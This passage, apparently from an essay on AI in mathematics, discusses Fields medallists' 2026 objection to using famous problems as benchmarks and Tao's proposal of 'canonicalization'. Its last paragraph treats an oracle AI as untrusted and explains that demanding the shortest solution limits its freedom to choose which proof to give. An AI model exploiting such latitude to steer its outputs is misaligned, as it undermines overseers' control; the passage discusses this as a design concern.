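By then, many mathematicians were objecting to the race itself. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by using famous problems as benchmarks. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), the medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving them as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked well while a person usually had to understand a problem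 deeply to solve it. An AI can break this link between solving and understanding even when it publishes everything, and an oracle that releases only a verdict breaks it by design.

The objection is weaker outside pure mathematics. A company that asks whether its software has a memory error wants the answer itself. Within mathematics, understanding can also follow a solution, as it did when Mazor and Pass replaced a much harder argument with an 18-page paper, but they had a published proof to start from.

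Tao's proposed remedy is to give more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his term for the final stage, "canonicalization", in which a result receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". For an oracle AI, the word means nearly the opposite. The canonical solution is usually the shortest one, so that an untrusted AI can't choose which solution to give. Choosing the right proof takes taste, so an AI asked to do it would have that choice again. The shortest formal proof might also be very hard to follow, since explanations, examples and familiar intermediate results all make a proof longer.
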